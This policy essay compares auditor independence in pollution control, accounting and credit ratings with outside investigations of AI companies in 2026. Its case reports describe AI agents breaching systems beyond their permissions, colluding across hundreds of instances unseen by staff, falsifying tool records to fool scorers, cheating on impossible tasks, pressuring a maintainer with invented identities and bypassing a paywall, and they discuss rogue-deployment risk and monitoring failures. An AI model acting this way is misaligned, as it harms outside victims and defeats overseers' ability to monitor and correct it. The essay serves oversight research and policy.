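Access to a model and its records is wasted if the auditor has a reason to hide what they find. In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. AI audits are too new to show how often this arrangement leads to false reports, but economists have measured the problem in pollution control and studied it in accounting and credit ratings.

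### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly outside audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution board. As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports, but the plants still chose and paid them.

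Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the pollution board. They took all 473 eligible plants in two regions, put 233 of them at random into a new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
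- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

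Plants in the old system paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. For particles in the air, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while back-checks at a sample of these plants found 59%. Auditors also reported 73% of plants just below the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

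The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported violations more often at plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest firms.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, reports a 28% reduction. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest audits reduced pollution where plants expected the board to act on the results. The board seldom threatened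 to close a plant or cut off its power for slightly exceeding the limit, but usually did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit.

The study had too few plants to test the four parts separately, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. Two years is also a short time, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

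The blog gulzar05 (2015) objected that nobody needed a long, expensive trial to learn that auditors do better when their clients don't choose and pay them. It called the old system, in which clients did both, a "disingenuous" baseline. That criticism may be fair for India, but Illinois's audit duty for frontier developers will start from much the same system.

Gujarat has used software to assign auditors at random since 2015, and plants pay a fixed price. India's 2025 national rules also provide for random selection, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. However, Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire their own auditors to check compliance, and that the rules leave the method of payment to later guidelines.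 Nearly half of the posts at the state pollution boards are vacant, so even an honest report may not lead to a penalty.

### When a false report pays

A calculation shows why the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on each other. Let *r* be the extra chance of renewal that an auditor gains by hiding a bad finding, *F* the fee, *d* the chance of detection and *P* the penalty. An auditor profits from a false report when *r* × *F* is greater than *d* × *P*.

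In this example with invented figures, an auditor earns $2 million a year from an AI developer and discovers that the developer broke its own safety framework. Hiding this would raise the chance of renewal from 40% to 90%, which is worth 0.5 × $2 million, or $1 million. It would also raise the chance of collecting this year's fee by 25 percentage points, worth another $0.5 million, because the developer might refuse to pay for a report it dislikes. The auditor would have a 5% chance of getting caught and losing $8 million in other business, an expected penalty of $0.4 million.

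| Arrangement | Gain from a false report | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $1.5 million | $0.4 million | Lying pays by $1.1 million |
| Random assignment; developer pays | $0.5 million | $0.4 million | Lying pays by $0.1 million |
| Developer chooses; a pool pays | $1 million | $0.4 million | Lying pays by $0.6 million |
| Random assignment; a pool pays | Nothing | $0.4 million | Lying costs $0.4 million |
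| Developer chooses and pays; back-checks raise detection to 25% | $1.5 million | $2 million | Lying costs $0.5 million |
| Random assignment, pool and back-checks | Nothing | $2 million | Lying costs $2 million |

The developer can still punish an honest auditor by disputing the bill if assignment is the only safeguard, and can still choose a lenient auditor if pooled payment is the only one. Back-checks are enough on their own in this example, but only if they are reliable. If they miss half of the false reports they examine, the chance of detection is 15% and the expected penalty falls to $1.2 million, which makes lying profitable again.

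The fixed fee also has to cover the cost of the work. An assigned auditor with nothing to gain from pleasing the developer could still save money by skipping tests.

Auditors care about more than money, but good intentions may not be enough to keep them honest. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It is more encouraging that the audit firms that worked under both systems in Gujarat became more truthful when the incentives changed.

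### Enron and the reform of financial audit

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). In February 2001, Andersen's staff discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's chief financial officer, who was also earning money from a partnership. According to documents that Fox News reported on in early 2002, the staff estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, decided the risks were manageable, and kept the client.

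Enron collapsed that December. Andersen gave up its licences in 2002 after a criminal conviction over its handling of the audit, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but the firm never recovered. The loss was much larger than the fees, yet the prospect of it didn't deter Andersen. Its staff may have thought detection unlikely, or the partners who stood to earn the fees may have expected others to bear most of the loss.

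Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay for their own audits, but a committee of independent directors, not management, now chooses the auditor. The act required audit partners to rotate every five years and barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines auditors and collects compulsory fees from audit firms and listed companies. In terms of the calculation, Congress mostly tried to raise the chance of detection and the penalty.

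*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Financial reporting seems to have improved, but the review found only weak evidence that the act was the cause, because it covered nearly all large listed companies at once and left no good comparison group. The evidence on inspections is somewhat better. Of 1,233 small audit firms, 607 stopped auditing listed companies, and on average they had done worse work than the firms that stayed. But clients didn't tend to leave auditors that received bad inspection reports, so publishing the reports did little to make companies choose better auditors.

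The PCAOB introduced its inspections in stages, which let researchers compare companies whose auditors already faced inspection with those whose auditors did not. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor came under the inspection regime. This suggests that investors trusted the figures more, but it doesn't prove that the figures were more accurate. An earlier summary, *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Leuz, 2015), lists Leuz as an economic adviser to the PCAOB and Gipper as a research fellow there.

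Some governments don't let the PCAOB inspect the auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, which allows another comparison. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* found better audits where the PCAOB could inspect. Countries that admit American inspectors may differ in other ways too, but the result is consistent with the earlier evidence.

Auditors who were inspected still missed a lot. The investment bank Bear Stearns received a clean audit report on 28 January 2008 and failed on 14 March. Coates and Srinivasan cite a study in which short sellers, who profit when share prices fall, showed some ability to predict which banks were weak before the crisis, and auditors showed none. An honest auditor who checks accounts against a standard can miss a danger that the standard doesn't cover. AI auditors who check a developer against its own safety framework will have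 the same problem.

The inspectors may also have become less strict. In its inspections for 2022 and 2023, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits it examined at the four largest firms. The figure fell to 20% for 2024 and 8% for 2025. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, writes in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. Meanwhile, the government replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff.

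Kramer suspects that the board removed findings its staff had proposed, but admits this is speculation. The audits may have improved instead. Ernst & Young's rate fell furthest, from 28% to 5%, and the board's new chair used to work there, so Kramer wants confirmation that the chair took no part in any challenge by the firm. Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps the draft reports secret. For AI, a falling number of audit findings would be just as hard to interpret unless someone outside the inspectorate could see which findings it had dropped.

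### Ratings paid for by borrowers

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay investors, and the borrower often pays for the rating. In a study cited by Duflo and colleagues, Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency that assessed the same complex securities. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and the difference between their assessments predicted later downgrades. An agency can therefore sell a rating that is less accurate than its own information would support.

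Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors, gave to the same companies. The ratings differed, and the gap was larger where the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The incentive calculation predicts this because a larger *F* increases the reward for leniency. Unlike the Gujarat trial, the comparison wasn't randomised, so other differences between the agencies could explain part of the gap.

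In 2008, the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for ratings upfront. This makes it harder for a borrower to withhold the fee after seeing a bad rating, but the borrower can still use another agency next time.

### The case for keeping the same auditor

An auditor needs time to learn how a client works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better where this learning is expensive, as with a large company's accounts. At an AI developer, a new auditor might spend months learning where the company keeps test logs and who can override a safeguard. Frequent changes of auditor could also make value drift harder to see.

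Reputation can also encourage honesty. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy charged more, even in Gujarat's old system. They expect reputation to matter more in markets with only a few firms, but add that recent American history shows it isn't enough. Some business ties between auditors and their clients may be harmless. Most of the accounting studies that Coates and Srinivasan reviewed found little sign that consulting fees made financial reports worse, though Congress drew the opposite lesson from Enron.

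Rotation alone is a weak remedy. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, but auditors still filed many false reports because a reputation for leniency could win them work at other plants. A better compromise for AI would be a single term of several years, with someone other than the developer choosing the auditor. The auditor would have time to learn about the company and could not win a renewal by being lenient.

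### What is different about AI

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. AI has few qualified auditors, and some of them have ties to AI companies. California's register of auditors may eventually show how many there are. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer, disqualifying one would remove a third of the supply, so the threat of disqualification might not be believable. Accounting has had a similar problem since Andersen's collapse, because four firms now audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market's value.

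The clients are also very large compared with the auditors. If the fee in the illustration were $10 million, a false report would be worth $7.5 million to the auditor. Even with a 25% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $30 million to deter it, and a small firm can't pay more than it has. For such firms, removing the gain by assigning auditors and paying them from a pool is more promising than threatening a large penalty.

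Gujarat's auditors measured pollution against legal limits, with standard equipment. AI has no settled standard for how much dangerous help a model may give, or how many times a tester should try to elicit it. So when a second auditor disagrees with the first, either could be honestly mistaken. An accuracy bonus might then reward auditors for guessing what their colleagues will report.

Back-checks are harder too. The Gujarat colleges could return to the same chimney ten days later, but an AI developer may have changed its model by then. Tests would be repeatable if the developer kept a frozen copy of the model and the auditor kept every transcript. But nobody can repeat an interview in the same way, or measure whether managers took a warning seriously. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by Rahman, in which the overseer secretly changes something and watches whether the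 inspector reports it. An overseer could test AI auditors this way by planting faults, like those in the trial audits of AI models.

### A pooled assessment fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, roughly $10 million to $50 million a year at 2025 levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications, and rotate assessors who work with a single company. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

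This would remove most of what an assessor gains from a false report. It would also give small assessors a steadier income than philanthropy does, and companies with larger AI budgets would contribute more. The plan doesn't include random back-checks, which were part of the package that worked in Gujarat. The fund could use part of its budget to pay a second team to repeat some assessments, and it could publish how often the two teams disagreed.

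The more serious weakness is that contributions would be voluntary, at least at first. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the initial money. A developer that disliked its report couldn't dismiss the assessor, but it could leave the fund. If a few companies supplied nearly all the money, the fund's managers would have much the same reason to please them as individual auditors have now. The companies might also agree among themselves that assessments should be lenient.

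Koivula and Tlaie take their inspiration from German business owners who set up a boiler inspection association after a brewery explosion in 1865. The association also insured the boilers. A factory owner whose boiler blew up lost the factory, whereas AI developers would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe and so have less reason to pay for strict inspectors.

A compulsory levy would be sturdier, provided the law also required developers to accept the assigned assessor and grant access. The plants in Gujarat had no choice about the auditor or the back-checks. But the PCAOB is also funded by compulsory fees, and its budget was still cut and its board replaced. A law creating an AI fund could fix the levy for several years at a time, stagger the terms of the fund's managers, and restrict the grounds for dismissing them. It could also require the fund to keep each assessor's original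 findings and show them to a second body, such as a legislature's audit office, so that neither the developers nor the fund could quietly remove a finding.

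## Case reports: outside investigations of AI companies

Apart from regulators, outsiders can so far investigate an AI company only on terms it accepts. METR took part in several such investigations in 2026, including three on quite different subjects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents that four companies use internally. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving.

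| | Four companies' internal agents | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it began | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a METR pilot | OpenAI agreed terms on 29 July | Anthropic offered METR access |
| Investigators | METR | Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people |
| Time | 16 February to 16 March | Six days at OpenAI | 12 August to 29 October |
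| Question | Could agents deliberately cause harm inside these companies? | Seven agreed questions about the agents | How fast are the models improving, and how much of that is due to AI? |
| Main access | Internal models, with their reasoning visible | About 1,300 transcripts, a message log and nine staff | Internal data, the private risk report and about 15 interviews |
| Company's control of the text | Approved the non-public evidence used | Could redact anything non-public | Could redact anything non-public |
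| Published | May | 26 August | 5 November |

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, was the first to disclose it publicly, on 16 July, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible until a week after the event because its monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test.

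OpenAI knew about earlier trouble. In August its staff told a security conference in Las Vegas that the problem went back to 7 May, when the company was testing an unreleased model. Agents had also compromised one of OpenAI's own systems by 4 July. The company fixed the weakness, believed it had solved the problem and resumed training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI added that it had missed several warning signs and that its agents had entered other outside systems (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

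The outside inquiry covered much less than this. METR had published a list of questions for such inquiries on 28 July. The next day, it agreed on seven questions with OpenAI and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Six resembled questions on METR's list: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed.

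That was reasonable to ask. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. This finding matters to anyone who designs tests, but it is also a convenient answer for OpenAI.

The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the intrusion, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. The researchers therefore investigated the agents but not the company, and their questions would not have revealed, for example, whether a manager had ignored a warning in June.

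### What six days allowed

OpenAI originally planned a two-day inquiry, then invited the researchers back twice. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they also received 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. Wijk and colleagues say they substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit, so stopping after two days would have given readers a noticeably worse account.

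The researchers also checked whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the log and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other investigators could test one company record against another in the same way, but the method works less well if the company has doctored both. OpenAI supplied both records in this case, though the researchers saw no sign that it had removed anything.

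The outside investigators could not question the main model involved, an internal research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The transcripts recorded what the agents did, but the investigators could not rerun the model under different instructions to see whether it would stop.

The transcripts were also hard to read because many were millions of words or word fragments long. The researchers took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on that model. Wijk and colleagues admit that the model made mistakes they didn't catch for some time, and they can't rule out that it lied to them. A competitor's model would have been more independent, but OpenAI presumably would not have wanted to send its transcripts to a competitor.

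The main findings are still well supported. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified tool records, apparently in small tests. The falsified records matter for audits in general, because auditors who rely on logs assume that the model they are examining can't change them. In October METR argued that companies should protect their recording tools as carefully as their most sensitive security systems.

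OpenAI redacted some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The researchers say they noted any other redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so the public account of the missed warnings relies on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company had outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validate key findings.

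By the end of August, OpenAI had slowed its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). It's hard to credit the inquiry with this, because OpenAI had its own evidence and had been embarrassed very publicly, and the researchers had agreed not to assess the repairs.

### Did California have to be told?

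OpenAI may not have had to report the breach under SB 53, even though its agents had attacked another company without anyone at OpenAI knowing. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and nothing in the public accounts suggests the kind of harm they require.

The remaining kind is deception by a model to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. The breach arguably qualifies, since some agents falsified records of their own actions. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, not honesty, so the exception for provoked deception doesn't clearly apply. The law also lists a serious cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one of the routes to catastrophe.

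OpenAI's lawyers would have good replies. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, when agents reasoned about altering their records, the purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people, and the alterations were small tests. The lawyers could say that cheating on an exam is different from escaping supervision, and that the episode revealed a fault in one research model without bringing a catastrophe closer.

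The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident after discovering it makes this harder. The evidence about concealment came from a long analysis, which Wijk and colleagues published 36 days after OpenAI had accepted responsibility. A company will often not know by the deadline whether its model deceived it, and the wording gives it an excuse to wait. AB 1, the California bill introduced in December, would require reports of loss-of-control incidents, so a company could report first and later investigate why the model acted as it did.

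It may be impossible to learn from the state whether OpenAI filed a report anyway, since California publishes only anonymised totals.

### Anthropic's public and private estimates

In the public text of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. It expressed more doubt in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

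The difference is small, but Anthropic's policy treats a sustained doubling as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but also judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public sentence may have been its honest best guess, but it understated the evidence by omitting that the judgment was close.

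This is probably the best public example of what an outsider can do with company documents. METR found the gap because it had both versions, and neither trying out the model nor carefully reading the published report would have revealed it. But the correction came about three months after the report, and at twice the old pace Anthropic would have made about six months' worth of progress in that time.

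### How METR reached "about twice"

In its full assessment, METR examined how quickly Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast this number had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

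Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the new slope was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made, in one year, nearly two years' worth of progress at the old rate. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fitted the data about as well.

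Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Most of the METR team settled on roughly 2 and said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. They guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain.

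In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. This number is much higher than the previous one, but it measures something else. Both could be true, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for a training run. METR gave the polls little weight, and had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI could do all of it. By November, METR thought something like this was happening.

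### The missing evidence

METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the subjects of that evidence, which included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down, but not its contents. It could state its main conclusions freely.

Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's concern is serious, since a report on the dangers of fast AI progress shouldn't teach competitors how to go faster. But a company could give the same reason to hide embarrassing evidence, and the public can't tell whether that happened here.

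The redactions matter more because the hidden evidence is hard to interpret. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Another group of experts could conclude from the same material that the true figure is 1.4, or 2.7. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but wants Congress to see the full text and supports a subpoena for it. A second group of readers bound by confidentiality would address the problem better than a longer public version.

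Each additional person who reads confidential material adds a security risk, including people at outside investigators such as METR. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. This check would have provided the most evidence about value drift of anything METR set out to examine, because a company can formally keep its promises while moving its resources elsewhere. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but an investigator who needs permission for each request can't insist. METR also acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions.

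METR also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review from October, relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report and was done under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic removed nothing from it. It was still the weaker check, so ranking these reports by the amount of redacted text would put them in the wrong order.

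### Four companies in the same month

The Frontier Risk Report is different because no incident prompted it. METR tested the most capable internal models at all four companies and studied how the companies used and monitored them. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved the non-public evidence it could use in the public report.

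The main conclusion, as summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that the agents these companies used internally were plausibly both able and motivated to begin a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without any human knowing. METR was describing something that could happen on a small scale.

OpenAI says its trouble began on 7 May, less than two months after the assessment period ended. In the Hugging Face breach, hundreds of its agents pursued a shared project that its staff knew nothing about. This wasn't quite a rogue deployment, because the staff had launched the agents themselves, but METR had been worrying about roughly the right thing. OpenAI had taken part in the pilot and still missed the warning signs, an example of how a good outside report can inform a company without making it act.

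Assessing several companies at once may make it easier for each to take part, since it won't be the only one with bad news. A weakness found at all four is also less likely to be one firm's mistake. But the main conclusion is of little use to a bank that has to choose between the four companies. It also describes models from February and March, and all four developers have had time to build new ones.

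### What companies report about themselves

From July to September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also got into outside organisations' systems during tests. Like OpenAI in its technical report, Anthropic chose what to investigate and what to publish. The European Commission has since asked both companies for documents.

Some of these disclosures are easier to check than others. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5 had invented identities to pressure a software maintainer during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute ran the test, so it could contradict Anthropic if the account were wrong. The institute said its own investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. In another case, Anthropic confirmed that Claude had bypassed a paywall to get vote counts in Georgia during an internal statistics project. The company says Claude reached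 no individual voter records, which is reassuring if its logs are complete.

A company's own account can cover much more than an outside inquiry limited to an agreed list of questions. OpenAI, not the three researchers, described the missed warnings and the failed monitoring. Such admissions are fairly believable because they make the company look bad, but its claims to have fixed the problem deserve less trust. After METR and Redwood found holes in OpenAI's internal monitoring later in the year, OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

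The two reports on Hugging Face would have been more useful together. OpenAI could have given the researchers its draft and let them mark each statement as confirmed, doubtful or unchecked. That would have taken a few more days and probably caused some arguments, but readers would have known which of the company's statements the researchers had confirmed.

### Cases nobody hears about

A single case can prove that something is possible. These investigations showed that, at a leading company in early 2026, hundreds of agents could work together against their instructions without their developer noticing, and a public risk report could express more confidence than the private one behind it. But we can't infer how often such things happen from three investigations, because of how the investigations came about.

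The Hugging Face breach became public because it had a victim outside OpenAI. OpenAI had found an earlier break-in to its own systems in the first week of July, but described it publicly only in August, after the Hugging Face breach had received wide news coverage. If the agents had gone no further than OpenAI's own computers, the company might never have mentioned the break-in. Other developers could have had many similar episodes, or hardly any.

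The available cases also depend on which companies agree to be investigated. METR's list of updates includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025 and none of any other developer's. A reader who counted published criticisms might conclude that Anthropic is the most careless company, when it may be the most willing to let METR review it. Companies with more to hide have more reason to refuse. Under terms like those of the October review, a company could also agree to a review and then veto what the investigators wrote, and the public might not know that the review had happened.

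The same few people also do much of this work. If METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, all three investigations may have missed it. A developer that falls out with METR has few other groups to invite.

Gujarat's environmental auditors faced random back-checks, and a similar system could work for AI incidents. A regulator could require every frontier developer to keep a log of incidents, however minor, and each year draw ten at random for outside investigation. The company couldn't steer investigators towards the cases it had handled well, and after a few years the results would give a rough idea of how often staff ignore warnings or describe incidents too favourably. The draw would still miss any incident the company had failed to notice, as OpenAI at first failed to notice what its agents were doing to Hugging Face.

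## Evaluators inside the companies: terms and disputes over independence

METR's three investigations in 2026 lasted between six days and eleven weeks. In September, after details of the Hugging Face breach became public, the heads of several AI companies promised to host embedded evaluators for longer periods, with nearly the same access as employees.

The main argument for embedding evaluators is that tests of a finished model, shortly before release, can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the breach, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and evaluators can't see these procedures by only querying the model. Apollo had an interest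 in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the breach supports the argument, since OpenAI had never released the main model involved.

An embedded evaluator can still learn very little if the company decides whom they may talk to and what they may publish. Companies have offered quite different terms so far, and a proposal from earlier in the year provides a scale for comparing them.

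### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, sorts audits into four levels by how confident readers can be in the result. At the lowest level, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At the highest, the auditor assumes the company may be trying to cheat.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can catch | What it can miss |
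|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several model versions, with safeguards on or off; some company documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use and decisions; interviews across departments | Sloppiness; selective reporting of good results | Long-running concealment; secret training runs |
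| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff; internal messages about safety | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering; hardware checks; inspections at short notice by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

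A level 1 auditor would probably miss the manager who repeats a failed safety test under easier conditions and reports only the second result. A level 2 auditor, who repeats a sample of the company's tests and reads its decision records, could well catch this unless staff had also kept the first test out of the records. Level 3 auditors are more likely to detect gradual drift because they review safety exceptions as managers make them.

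The proposal also warns that an auditor can assess a product correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, a developer's best-known model may be well controlled while an internal research model has far broader permissions. Customers may reach a model through a secure connection while its weights sit on a poorly protected server. Findings can also become outdated quickly. If the developer changes which questions it sends to an older model, last month's test of a hospital chatbot may no longer apply. Auditors should therefore state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding when those assumptions no longer hold.

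Very roughly, a level 1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a frontier developer. In January, level 1 was already possible, and Brundage and his co-authors expected level 2 to be possible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only if serious investment began soon. They recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 4 might eventually be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

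Several of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if companies accepted these recommendations. That is a reason for caution about their view of how much auditing the world needs, though it hardly affects the usefulness of the scale.

### What the companies promised

Anthropic made its pledge first, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI promised "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

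On 18 September, more than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and leaders of several evaluation groups, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how to make such promises credible. They wanted evaluators to have the same access as a senior employee who does comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, but with exceptions for customers' data. They also said that evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board, and that companies should not sue them or cut off their funding over unflattering findings.

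The letter is weaker on who chooses the evaluators. It says that companies should pick several groups that they don't own, govern or do other significant business with, and that pay must not depend on the findings. But a company could meet these conditions and still choose and pay its own evaluators, as the Gujarat factories did when their auditors were hiding violations. The letter also asks for funding that evaluators can rely on even after a harsh report, which would remove part of the problem.

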